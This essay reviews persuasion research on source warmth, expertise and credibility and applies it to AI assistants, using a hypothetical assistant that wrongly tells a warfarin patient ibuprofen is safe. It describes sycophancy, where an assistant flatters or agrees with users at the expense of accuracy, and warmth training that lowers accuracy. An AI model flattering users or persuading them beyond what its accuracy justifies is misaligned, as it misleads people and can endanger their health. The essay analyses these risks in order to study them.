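# Do Warmth and Perceived Expertise Together Make AI More Persuasive?

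## What warmth, expertise and interaction mean

People who take advice judge the adviser as well as the advice. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how a speaker's apparent honesty and knowledge affect what listeners believe. The same question now arises for AI assistants, because a company can make an assistant sound friendlier or more authoritative without making its answers more accurate.

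Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The assistant answers in a plain voice that a few tablets will do no harm. This is wrong, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Another assistant gives the same wrong answer in a friendly voice, starting with a word of sympathy and ending with good wishes. If each assistant appears both with and without a line stating that it specialises in drug safety, there are four versions of the same wrong answer.

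Which version will convince the most users, and does the friendly voice add more when the assistant also claims expertise than when it doesn't? The medical content is identical in all four versions, so any difference in belief must come from how the speaker seems. Such a difference would not by itself show excess persuasion, meaning belief change beyond what the assistant's accuracy and evidence justify.

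### The impressions and their effects

Warmth is the impression that a speaker is friendly and means well. Competence is the impression that a speaker is capable in general. Perceived expertise is the narrower impression that a speaker knows the particular subject, whether or not this is true. Trustworthiness is the impression that a speaker will honestly say what they believe.

Liking differs from warmth because it is the listener's own positive feeling toward the speaker. Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, trace liking to physical attractiveness, similarity and familiarity, and assume that people almost certainly see those they like as warm. The assumption is reasonable, but a person can seem warm without being liked, as when a patient finds a nurse kind but doesn't like her.

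Perceived warmth and expertise depend on the listener, and a job title is only one of the things that produce them. Clark and colleagues had 235 undergraduates read a conversation in which a man recommends a bank to a colleague. In one version he cites the bank's interest rate and the share of satisfied customers, and in the other he describes a friend who got a good loan there. On a five-point scale, the story made him seem slightly warmer (3.80 against 3.70) and noticeably less competent (3.38 against 3.65). So an assistant's choice of evidence can shift both impressions, even if its tone and label stay the same.

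Persuasion is a change in belief or attitude that a message causes. Reliance is following an assistant's advice in a decision, with or without such a change. For example, the warfarin patient might doubt the answer but take the ibuprofen anyway because the pharmacy is shut. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong.

### Two schemes that overlap badly

The older way of dividing up these impressions comes from Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which ran many of the early experiments on persuasion. It splits source credibility, or how believable a speaker seems, into two parts. *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising* (Mualla, 1986) quotes the group's 1953 definition. Expertness, now usually called expertise, is the extent to which listeners see the speaker as a source of valid assertions. Trustworthiness is their confidence that the speaker intends to pass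 on the assertions he considers most valid. A credible speaker seems likely to know the truth and to tell it. Neither part requires friendliness, so listeners could give a curt pharmacist top ratings on both.

The newer division comes from research on stereotypes. In 2002, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. It holds that people judge social groups mainly on warmth and competence, because they need to know whether a stranger intends good or ill and whether the stranger can act on that intention. Each combination of the two judgments typically attracts a different emotion. Groups seen as warm and competent attract admiration, and groups seen as neither attract contempt. Groups seen as warm but incompetent (older people, in American data) attract pity, and those seen as competent but cold (the rich) attract envy.

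In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick extended the scheme to judgements of individuals. They noted that individuals judged warmer also tend to be judged modestly more competent, which psychologists call a halo effect, whereas groups judged high on one trait are often judged low on the other.

The two schemes match poorly in two places, so expertise and trustworthiness are not simply other names for competence and warmth.

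Sincerity is harder to classify. Fiske and colleagues list it as a trait of warmth, along with trustworthiness and friendliness, but concede that "one could quibble" over combining trust with warmth. The Yale scheme places sincerity under credibility and leaves out friendliness. Later authors have often merged the two vocabularies. In *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, Fiske and Dupree describe trustworthiness as the motivation to be truthful and then class trustworthy people as warm. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* uses "warmth" for the perceived motivation to be sincere. The credibility tradition was also inconsistent, since Mualla reports that Berlo and his associates counted "friendly" among the signs of trustworthiness.

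This distinction matters in the warfarin example. A sympathetic opening line makes an assistant seem friendly, while a sentence admitting that the answer may be wrong and that a pharmacist should confirm it makes the assistant seem sincere. The two would probably have opposite effects on whether the patient takes the tablet, yet a study could report either as an effect of "warmth".

Questionnaire research suggests that listeners partly distinguish honesty from kindness. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to rate the author of an invented science blog on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three clusters, which became the scales of the Muenster inventory: expertise, integrity (honest, sincere, fair) and benevolence (considerate, responsible, moral). Integrity and benevolence correlated at 0.63,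 where 1 is a perfect match. Expertise and benevolence correlated at 0.37, but only at 0.16 once the researchers held integrity constant, so most of the link between seeming kind and seeming knowledgeable overlapped with seeming honest. The word "helpful" sounds like a measure of kindness but grouped with expertise, which should worry people who design assistants.

Stereotype researchers also now often split warmth in two. *As warm as competent, really?* distinguishes friendliness from morality, which includes honesty. It cites experiments by Koch and colleagues using economic games, in which friendliness guided people's behaviour when loyalty was at stake and morality guided it when deception was at stake. An assistant's advice to a patient looks more like the deception game, since the patient has to decide whether to believe it.

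Competence and expertise also fit each other poorly. Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022) point out in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* that competence covers many traits without implying knowledge of any specific topic. A lawyer may seem highly competent and know nothing about drug interactions. Common measures also mix the two concepts. The competence score in James C. McCroskey's *Source Credibility Measures*, a widely used questionnaire, adds up "intelligent", "expert" and four other items, and the expertise scale of the Muenster inventory also includes "intelligent". Researchers who want to know whether users think an assistant understands a particular drug, such as warfarin, therefore have to ask about that drug specifically.

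| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Yale group | Stereotype content model | McCroskey's scale | Muenster inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, honest | Trustworthiness | Warmth | Trustworthiness | Integrity |
| Caring, considerate | No place | Warmth | Goodwill | Benevolence |
| Intelligent | No separate place | Competence | Competence | Expertise |
| Expert on the subject | Expertise | Competence | Competence | Expertise |

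McCroskey warns users of the scale not to sum its three scores into one. Early experiments often combined impressions similarly, by changing several at once. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription carried the name of either a medical journal, which 94.7% of the students rated trustworthy, or a mass-circulation picture magazine, which 5.9% rated trustworthy. The students rated the sources only on trustworthiness. But a medical journal also seems more expert on drugs than a picture magazine, so a difference in persuasion between the two could come from either trustworthiness or perceived expertise.

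### How an assistant gets its manner

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers give it a personality mainly through written instructions or further training. The model receives the instructions, which might ask for short answers or a caring tone, together with the user's question. In further training, developers collect answers in the style they want, or people's ratings of alternative answers, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make answers of that kind more likely. Warmth training is further training on friendlier versions of the model's own answers. Developers can easily delete an instruction, but the effects of training stay in the model. Either method may change the content of the answers as well as the tone.

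Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is the change in content that people most often fear. If the patient writes "I've always taken ibuprofen with my warfarin, so it must be fine", a sycophantic model agrees. A warm assistant can sympathise about the headache and still advise against the ibuprofen. Warmth is an impression in the user's mind, while sycophancy is a fault in the answers, so either can occur without the other.

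Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine. A user who believes that the assistant worries about her is anthropomorphising it, but she is not necessarily doing so if she finds its wording friendly. Although the stereotype content model rests on perceived intentions, researchers have already used it to study how people see consumer brands and artificial intelligence, as *Embodied Digital Technologies* notes.

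### Four cells and a difference of differences

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so their effects do not simply add. A researcher needs to test all four versions of the assistant to detect an interaction. Suppose users rate how sure they are that ibuprofen is safe for them, from 0 to 100, before and after reading the assistant's answer. Each cell below shows the average shift toward the wrong answer, in points, for one version. The numbers are invented.

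| Pattern | Plain | Warm only | Expert only | Both | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 4 | 7 | 10 | 18 | +5 |
| Interfering | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | −2 |
| Crossover | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 | −5 |

The last column comes from two subtractions and then a third:

(both − expert only) − (warm only − plain)

The first bracket is the effect of the friendly voice when the assistant claims expertise, and the second is its effect when the assistant does not. In the additive row, the friendly voice adds 3 points either way, so the interaction is zero. In the reinforcing row, it adds 3 points without the claim and 8 with it, so the interaction is 5 points. In the interfering row, it still helps the assistant that claims expertise, but by only 1 point. In the crossover row, it adds 3 points without the claim and subtracts 2 with it, as might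 happen if users found a chatty specialist less convincing than a serious one.

Starting from expertise instead of warmth gives the same number, because both routes reduce to both − warm only − expert only + plain. Statisticians usually write the four cells as one equation:

shift = a + b·W + c·E + d·(W × E)

Here W is 1 for the friendly voice and 0 for the plain one, and E is 1 with a claim to expertise and 0 without one. In every row of the table, a is 4, b is 3 and c is 6. Only d, the difference of differences, varies.

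Ranking the four versions by persuasiveness cannot show whether warmth and expertise reinforce each other, though people often mistakenly conclude that they do when the warm, expert version ranks highest. The "both" cell is the highest in the additive row, and even in the interfering row, where each trait weakens the other's effect.

The answer also depends on the scale. In the additive row, the friendly voice adds 3 points in both comparisons, but it increases the shift by 75% without the claim to expertise and by only 30% with it. That would count as interference if effects were measured in percentages. Ceilings cause a similar problem. If the claim to expertise alone had already brought the average user to 97 out of 100, the friendly voice could add at most 3 more points, however persuasive it was.

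Verbal theories often imply one of these patterns without naming it. According to Crano and Riffat's *The Demise of Trust*, Hovland held roughly that listeners discount an expert who stands to gain from their agreement, and that they do not usually find an honest speaker credible if the speaker lacks expertise. If so, trustworthiness and expertise each add little without the other, which is the reinforcing pattern. But because the claim concerns trustworthiness, it applies to a friendly voice only if listeners take friendliness as a sign of honesty.

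Experiments do not always test all four combinations of high and low warmth and competence. Linne and colleagues asked 92 people to read a favourable review of a shower foam, supposedly based on the comments of one social group. The competent but cold sources were lawyers and career women, the warm but less competent ones were housewives and disabled people, and students were high on both. A manipulation check, which measures whether participants noticed the difference an experiment was meant to create, showed that they had. Lawyers and career women scored 3.67 for warmth on a seven-point scale, while housewives and disabled people scored 5.03. Attitudes to the foam, also out of seven, averaged 3.49 for the competent but cold sources, 2.45 for the warm but less competent ones and 3.40 for the students.

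So warmth added nothing to competence here. The interaction is still unknown, because no group was low on both. If x is the missing average, the difference of differences is 3.40 − 2.45 − 3.49 + x, or x − 2.54. The effects would be additive if a cold and incompetent source scored exactly 2.54, interfere with each other if it scored lower, and reinforce each other if it scored higher. The students were also an awkward choice for the "both" cell. Most participants were students themselves and felt much more similar to that group than to the others, so the cell differed from the rest in more than warmth and competence.

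## What experiments with human speakers lead one to expect

For more than seventy years, psychologists have changed the apparent source of a message and measured how readers respond. Most of their experiments changed only one impression of the source at a time. The experiments give a fairly good idea of how credibility affects persuasion and a rougher idea of how likability does, but only a handful are relevant to speakers who have both.

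### Credible sources and their fading advantage

Hovland and Weiss used four topics: antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The Yale students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later, the senior experimenter visited their history class as a guest lecturer and asked them to read four short articles, each with the name of its author or periodical at the end. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either source could plausibly have written either version. The students gave their opinions straight after reading and again, without warning, four weeks later. Attendance was optional, and only 61 students came all three times, leaving 244 article readings for the main analysis.

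To measure persuasion, the researchers took the share of readings after which a student's opinion moved towards the article and subtracted the share after which it moved away. This net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The source's name affected what students accepted but had no visible effect on how much they learned, since they answered about as many of four factual questions correctly for trusted sources (3.36) as for distrusted ones (3.26). The gap in persuasion varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36.0% for the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and zero for the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. On cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than the trusted *Fortune* magazine, but this may be chance because there were only about thirty readings on each side.

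Four weeks later the overall gap had gone, with the net change down to 12.3% for the trusted sources and up to 14.0% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that distrust at first stops readers from accepting what they have learned, and that readers gradually stop connecting the content with its source. Psychologists call this delayed gain for a distrusted source a sleeper effect. It doesn't always appear, but Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that it did when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at the start.

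The experiment compared trusted sources such as Oppenheimer with distrusted ones such as *Pravda*, and had no neutral source. The trusted names may have increased persuasion, the distrusted names may have reduced it, or both. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. This limits what the result implies for an AI assistant, because a company that adds "specialises in drug safety" to a plain assistant is starting with something closer to a neutral source than to *Pravda*.

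A later meta-analysis gives a better idea of the usual size of the effect. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 data sets with 4,502 participants, all from studies that measured attitudes at least twice after the message. Credible sources beat non-credible ones by 0.42 standard deviations at first and by 0.23 later, on average about two weeks after the message. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread. At 0.42, the average reader of the credible source ends up more persuaded than about two thirds of the readers of the other one.)

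The advantage depended heavily on readers' prior attitudes and knowledge. It was largest, at 0.75, among people who had no prior attitude on the issue and little or moderate knowledge of it. Among people who already had an attitude, it was 0.33 if they knew little or a moderate amount and 0.24 if they knew a lot. A patient asking for the first time whether ibuprofen goes with warfarin looks much more like the 0.75 group. The effect in that group fell to 0.35 by the later measurement, but the decline matters little if the patient takes the tablet the same evening.

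There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect from an assistant's label. First, Kumkale and colleagues included only studies whose participants had noticed the difference in credibility, and those studies usually compared a clearly good source with a clearly bad one. Second, small cues online seem to have less effect. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pooled 18 experiments with 14,188 people and found that source cues and signs of social approval raised the perceived credibility of information by about 0.31 standard deviations. Their effect on persuasion may well be smaller.

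*How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) also describes a second kind of sleeper effect, in which a weak message from a credible source becomes more persuasive over time instead of fading. An experiment that measures belief only once, right after the answer, could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lasting effect.

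*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004), the broadest survey of this work, covers five decades of experiments and is meant mainly to tell practitioners when to use a credible source. It concludes that high credibility generally persuades better than low credibility but becomes a liability under certain conditions. The review groups those conditions by source, message, channel, receiver and destination. Researchers had studied message and receiver most, so the literature contained much more on how credibility combines with, say, the reader's prior opinion than on how it combines with another trait of the same speaker, which is the combination that matters for a warm and expert assistant.

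### Likable speakers

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports the best-known experiment on likability. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which a university administrator described undergraduates as either responsible and rewarding to work with or immature and a disappointment. He then argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to three terms a year, giving two arguments or six. Chaiken also varied involvement, meaning how much the reader has at stake, by telling some students that they would later discuss the same topic and others a different one. The analysis covered 183 students.

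On a 15-point scale, participants who expected to discuss a different topic moved 2.59 points towards the likable administrator's position and 1.18 points towards the unlikable one's. Those who expected to discuss the administrator's topic moved 2.48 and 1.88 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of arguments affected their opinions instead. This fits the idea that people rely more on the arguments and less on the speaker when they have more at stake.

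This evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. Liking added 1.41 points for uninvolved students and 0.60 for involved ones, a difference of 0.81 points that Chaiken reports was not statistically significant (p = .25). The matching test for the number of arguments was not significant either (p = .24). An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both.

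In a second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, Chaiken compared a likable speaker who gave one argument with an unlikable speaker who gave five. The interaction between speaker and timing was significant. When the change to three terms was years away, students moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. When the change would come soon, they moved more for the unlikable speaker (3.73 points, compared with 2.78), although that difference could be chance. The design can't separate the effect of liking from that of the number of arguments, because the two always changed together.

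Chaiken's first experiment also found, more importantly for AI assistants, that students rated the administrator who praised undergraduates as more expert, trustworthy, sincere and unbiased, as well as more likable, although he had shown no extra knowledge of sleep or term dates. Among the uninvolved students, perceived expertise, but not perceived attractiveness, predicted opinion change. Chaiken concluded that if these students were using a simple rule, it was probably about experts.

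If this halo effect holds for assistants, a friendly voice persuades partly by making the assistant seem more knowledgeable. An explicit claim to expertise would already give that impression, so the friendly voice would add less. This is a reason to expect the two traits to interfere with each other, and to measure perceived expertise in every version of an assistant, including those without an expertise label.

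A similar problem is that better arguments can make their source seem more expert. Several experiments that varied argument quality, including one by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), found this in passing. An assistant that gives a detailed, orderly answer about drug interactions may therefore seem expert even without a label.

### Two models of how source traits work

Two theories organise most of this research. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route, on which people think carefully about the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they go by simple cues. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing, and adds that people put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident in a judgement. In both models, people think carefully only if they are able and motivated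 to. Petty and colleagues cite two experiments from around 1970 in which credibility mattered more to readers with low involvement, as both models would predict.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) object to the sharp division between two routes and propose a rival model with one. In their view, a speaker's credentials and arguments are both evidence, and people treat them in the same basic way. This dispute matters less here than it might because, as Linne and colleagues note, in all three models a source trait can act as a shortcut, a bias, or a reason to read more or less closely.

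A trait works as a shortcut when readers apply a rule such as "experts are usually right" or "I usually agree with people I like". Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, gave people a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility affected their attitudes.

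Both rules favour a speaker who is warm and expert, but the models don't specify how people combine them. Readers might add the two up, or they might stop once one rule has made them confident enough, as the heuristic-systematic model suggests. For example, a patient already convinced that the assistant specialises in drug safety may not need a second reason to agree. Warmth would then add little to expertise, and the effects would interfere.

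Chaiken and Maheswaran found that when the task was important and the message clear, people went by the arguments alone. When the message is ambiguous, a credible source can make the same arguments look better, even to careful readers. For example, the warfarin patient might read that ibuprofen is "generally well tolerated for short periods". This sounds like permission if it comes from a specialist, but evasive if the patient distrusts the source. Warmth could add to this effect if the patient assumes that a caring adviser would have mentioned any danger. The patient would then have to believe that the adviser would both know of the danger and mention it, which is an argument that warmth and expertise reinforce each other. Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment doesn't test this, because they varied credibility as a single quantity.

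Source traits also influence how closely people read. Close reading makes an answer more persuasive if its argument is good and less persuasive if it is bad.

*The Bi-directional Relationship* (2018) adds that a source's trait can serve as evidence for the message, as when an attractive person recommends a beauty product. It also adds that naming a credible source after the message can make readers more confident in their own thoughts about it. An assistant that states its speciality at the end of an answer could therefore have a different effect from one that states it at the start.

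### Likable laypeople and dislikable experts

René Ziegler and Michael Diehl criticised the field for studying source traits one at a time. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* (Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther, 2002) reports two experiments on combinations of traits. The first varied likability, expertise and the quality of the arguments. The second replaced likability with honesty. The researchers expected readers to find a mixed speaker, such as a dislikable expert or a likable layperson, more surprising than a consistent one, and so to read more closely.

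The results agreed. Strong arguments persuaded better than weak ones when the speaker was a dislikable expert or a likable layperson. Argument quality made no reliable difference when the speaker was a likable expert or a dislikable layperson. People apparently scrutinized the likable expert less, which is worrying if the expert is wrong.

In the second experiment, this pattern appeared among people low in need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking. Ziegler and Diehl report in *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics* that these readers weighed the arguments when the speaker was an untrustworthy expert or a trustworthy layperson. When expertise and trustworthiness matched, they simply agreed more with the trustworthy expert than with the untrustworthy layperson.

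This finding complicates tests for an interaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effects of warmth and expertise add up exactly, as in the previous section's additive example. Suppose also that only the mixed speakers get a close reading, which adds 2 points to a strong answer and subtracts 2 from a weak one.

| Answer | Plain | Warm only | Expert only | Both | Difference of differences |
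|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close reading | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Strong, mixed speakers read closely | 4 | 9 | 12 | 13 | −4 |
| Weak, mixed speakers read closely | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 | +4 |

The same habit of reading appears to make warmth and expertise reinforce each other when an answer is wrong, which is where the harm lies, and interfere with each other when it is right. A researcher who tested only correct answers might therefore see only the interference and conclude that a warm expert is nothing to worry about.

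This may not carry over to AI. Ziegler and colleagues' low-low speaker was dislikable, whereas a plain assistant is neutral, and users may not be surprised by a friendly assistant without credentials. They might be more surprised by a friendly specialist if they expect software to be knowledgeable and cold.

How closely people read a message also depends on their mood. Ziegler and Diehl put people in a good or bad mood and varied whether a speaker was trustworthy and whether most people shared the speaker's position. People read least closely when both traits matched their mood and most closely when both clashed with it, with mixed speakers in between. People in a good mood therefore gave little scrutiny to a trustworthy speaker with majority support, while people in a bad mood gave that speaker a lot. If warmth and expertise work the same way, users in a good mood would be the least careful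 readers of a warm expert. A user in a bad mood, such as a patient with a bad headache, might read more carefully, unless the expert's warmth improved their mood first.

Readers may also wonder why a speaker is being friendly. In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), from consumer research, people learn over their lives how advertisers and salespeople work. Once they recognise a compliment as a sales technique, they respond to it as one instead of taking it at face value. On this account, warmth could make an assistant less persuasive, particularly if it also advertises its credentials and belongs to a company with something to sell.

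Some older findings fit this account, though none is a proper test of it. Hovland and Weiss describe an earlier study of an Army film, in which viewers who thought its purpose was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was informative. But Hovland and Weiss point out that suspicious viewers may be harder to persuade in general. In Chaiken's second experiment, students judged the speaker who praised their university to be friendlier and warmer but less sincere. Flattery is a plausible cause of the lower sincerity rating, but that speaker also gave only one argument, which may have seemed weak. People also criticise AI assistants for flattery.

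### Competent or warm, depending on the reader's goal

Linne and colleagues came closest to comparing warmth with competence directly. In their first study, the shower-foam experiment from the previous section, competent but cold groups were more persuasive than warm but less competent ones. Students, who were high on both, were no more persuasive than the competent but cold groups. The researchers had thought warmth might matter more than competence, as research on first impressions often finds.

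The gap between the competent and the warm groups was fairly large, at 0.73 standard deviations (p = .003). Lazy reading does not easily explain it. Participants rated the foam's features much higher when strong arguments supported them (6.27) than when weak ones did (3.96), and the source did not alter this difference. The competent groups also did not produce clearly more favourable thoughts about the foam than the warm ones. So participants seem to have read the review fairly carefully and still been influenced directly by the source. The two models usually predict such direct effects mainly when people make little effort.

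Speakers who seemed generally competent were also more persuasive than those who seemed to know the subject. In a pilot study, people had credited housewives with the most expertise on the product, a shower foam, but lawyers and career women persuaded better. If assistants work the same way, one that seems generally clever could be more persuasive about drugs than one that seems to know about drugs. However, a shower foam is a poor test of this, since few people think they need an expert to choose one.

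Linne and colleagues suspected that participants had wanted to be accurate because they were evaluating something without personal contact. They tested this in a second study with 203 people, nearly all students. Before reading the review, participants spent a minute imagining a game in a forest with ropes strung between the trees. Some imagined moving very carefully to avoid touching the ropes, which was meant to make them want to be accurate. Others imagined holding hands with fellow players, with no penalty for touching the ropes, which was meant to make them want connection. A manipulation check confirmed that the two groups had imagined the game differently.

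Which groups persuaded better now depended on the reader's motive. Competent but cold groups did better after the careful game, and warm but less competent groups did better after the cooperative one. This interaction was just significant (p = .046) and accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. Students again had no advantage, even though participants saw them as fairly high on both traits. Linne and colleagues concluded that the effects of warmth and competence don't add together, and that persuasion depends on whether the source has the trait that matches the reader's motive.

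This is a sensible hypothesis, but the data behind it are thin. The first study had only a 66% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In the second, a test across all six combinations of source and motive found no significant difference (p = .33), and the pattern emerged from narrower comparisons, including one planned in advance. Participants' ratings of the sources give only partial support. After the cooperative game, those who saw their source as warmer liked the foam more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and perceived competence mattered little (0.08). After the careful game, however, the coefficients for competence (0.16) and warmth (0.13) were nearly equal and neither was significant, which is weak evidence that readers who wanted accuracy relied on competence.

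The two studies also gave opposite results on one measure, participants' ratings of individual features of the foam. These ratings were significantly higher in the competent groups in the first study (5.61 against 4.52), but significantly higher in the warm groups in the second (5.59 against 5.11, averaged over both motives). Linne and colleagues say little about this reversal, and it seems premature to make any general claim about which trait is stronger.

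Both studies used one product and the same five social groups. The interaction in the second study is between source and motive, so it doesn't supply the condition missing from the first. The researchers recommend adding a cold and incompetent group, and a source that people see as warm and competent because of its profession, such as physicians. An AI assistant would suit such a study because a researcher can change its tone and its label separately.

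### Four predictions for AI assistants

Experiments with human speakers support four rival predictions about how persuasive an assistant would be if it seemed both warm and expert. Each prediction implies a different result when researchers test all four combinations of the two traits.

The effects of friendliness and expertise may add together if users treat them as separate reasons to agree. Each trait should then increase persuasion by itself, and the interaction between them should be close to zero. A non-significant interaction would not be enough to support this prediction, because Chaiken's 0.81-point interaction was also non-significant, yet it was more than half the size of the effect of liking on uninvolved students. The experiment has to be large enough to rule out any interaction that would matter in practice.

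Warmth and perceived expertise may reinforce each other. This would happen if users trusted an adviser's knowledge only when the adviser seemed to mean well, but no experiment described here demonstrates it. If the two do reinforce each other, perceived expertise should increase persuasion more when the AI is warm than when it is not (a positive difference of differences), for both good and bad answers. If that difference is positive for bad answers and negative for good ones, the more likely explanation is that users read the warm expert less closely.

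Interference has more arguments behind it, though little direct evidence. Warmth may work partly by making the assistant seem expert, users may need only one good reason to agree, or they may distrust a specialist who tries to charm them. All three explanations imply a negative difference of differences, meaning that a friendly voice adds less persuasion when the assistant is labeled an expert, but ratings of expertise and sincerity can help distinguish them. If warmth works through perceived expertise, the friendly voice should raise ratings of expertise mainly when there is no label. If one reason is enough, the friendly voice should add little persuasion once the assistant is labeled an expert, even though ratings of expertise and sincerity hold steady. If users are suspicious, they should rate the friendly specialist as less sincere, and it might even persuade them less than the plain-spoken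 one. Researchers would also have to rule out a ceiling effect.

Finally, the result may depend on the user's goal. Someone who asks about warfarin mostly wants a correct answer, while someone who talks to an assistant late at night may mostly want company. If Linne and colleagues are right, expertise should persuade the first user and warmth should persuade the second. The table uses invented numbers to show an extreme case in which each user responds to only one trait.

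| Users | Plain | Warm only | Expert only | Both | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want accuracy | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Want connection | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Average of equal groups | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The average looks perfectly additive, even though the two traits don't add up for any individual user. To distinguish this prediction from the additive one, researchers also have to vary or measure users' goals. The prediction is supported if warmth has a larger effect on users who want connection and expertise has a larger effect on those who want accuracy.

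## How much belief change accuracy would justify

The four predictions are about which version of an assistant persuades most, but they don't establish whether that persuasion is a problem. If an assistant is nearly always right about drug interactions, a friendly voice may help patients by getting more of them to believe the assistant. Calling a version too persuasive requires a figure for how much its users should have changed their beliefs.

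### A standard from Bayes' rule

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a particular painkiller is safe with warfarin. The user has no idea and puts the chance that it is safe at 50%. The assistant is right on 80% of such yes-or-no questions. In 100 such questions, with the painkiller safe in 50 cases and dangerous in the other 50, the assistant answers "safe" in 40 of the safe cases and, wrongly, in 10 of the dangerous ones. So 40 of its 50 "safe" answers are right, and a user who hears "safe" should move from 50% to 80%.

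Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, extends this to any starting belief:

justified belief = p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q))

Here p is the user's belief in the assistant's answer before the assistant gives it, and q is the assistant's accuracy. When p is 50%, the formula reduces to q. A user who starts at 20% should end at 50%, and one who starts at 90% should end at about 97%.

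The formula assumes that the assistant is equally accurate whichever answer is true, but a real assistant might lean towards reassurance. Suppose it says "safe" for 95% of safe combinations but also for 40% of dangerous ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is still 77.5%. However, a user who starts at 50% should become only 70% confident that a combination is safe after hearing "safe", but 92% confident that it is dangerous after hearing "dangerous".

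Sycophancy is the extreme case. Suppose users are right 80% of the time and the assistant always repeats their opinion. The assistant is then also right 80% of the time, but its agreement gives users no reason to become more confident, because it would have agreed whatever they thought. A high accuracy score justifies belief change only if the answers don't depend on what the user already thinks.

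The formula also assumes that the user has only the answer to go on. If the assistant explains why ibuprofen is risky and the patient can check the explanation against the leaflet in the box, the explanation is further evidence and may justify more than 80%. This matters less when comparing two tones, because both versions can include the same explanation.

The standard is what users would believe if they knew how accurate their assistant was, which most don't. A user can meet this standard and still be wrong. A patient who is 80% sure of a false answer from an 80% accurate assistant has believed it exactly as much as the assistant's record supports, but may still end up in hospital after acting on it.

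### Two ways for friendliness to add excess

Excess persuasion is the user's actual belief in the assistant's answer minus the justified belief. Both start from the same point, so this equals the actual change in belief minus the justified change. A negative result means the user believes the assistant too little.

A friendlier version can raise the excess by making users believe its answers more, or by making the answers less accurate, which justifies less belief. The numbers below are illustrative and assume users start at 50%.

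| | Plain | Friendly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual belief | 82 | 87 | +5 |
| Justified belief (the assistant's accuracy) | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Excess persuasion | 2 | 13 | +11 |

The friendly voice increases belief by 5 points and lowers the belief change that accuracy would justify by 6 points, so the excess grows by 11 points. Neither change looks large alone. An experiment that shows everyone the same wording in two tones can detect only the increase in belief, and a test of the answers without users can detect only the drop in justified belief change.

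The second contribution is a real possibility. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to show even surface-level warmth could make them less accurate. How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on the user's starting belief. For someone already 90% confident, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 74% lowers the justified belief by only about 1 percentage point.

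Excess persuasion and an interaction between warmth and expertise can each occur without the other. Suppose warmth training lowers accuracy by 6 points, and a line claiming expertise doesn't change the answers. The loss is then the same with or without the line, so it cancels out in the difference of differences. Warmth and expertise could have perfectly additive effects on belief, and the warm expert could still be far more persuasive than its accuracy justified.

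### Whether a friendly tone is evidence

Among people, a friendly voice is often relevant to whether an answer is right, though I have treated it as irrelevant in the example so far. A pharmacist who is kind to customers may also take more care over their prescriptions, and a pharmacist's licence is evidence of training. A listener can sensibly give some weight to either.

A cue justifies extra belief if answers that come with it are right more often than answers that come without it. Suppose assistants that claim to specialise in drug safety are right 90% of the time, because many of them look up each question in a drug database, and other assistants are right 80% of the time. The claim then justifies 10 extra points of belief for a user who starts at 50%. If the claim adds 15 points, 5 of them are excess.

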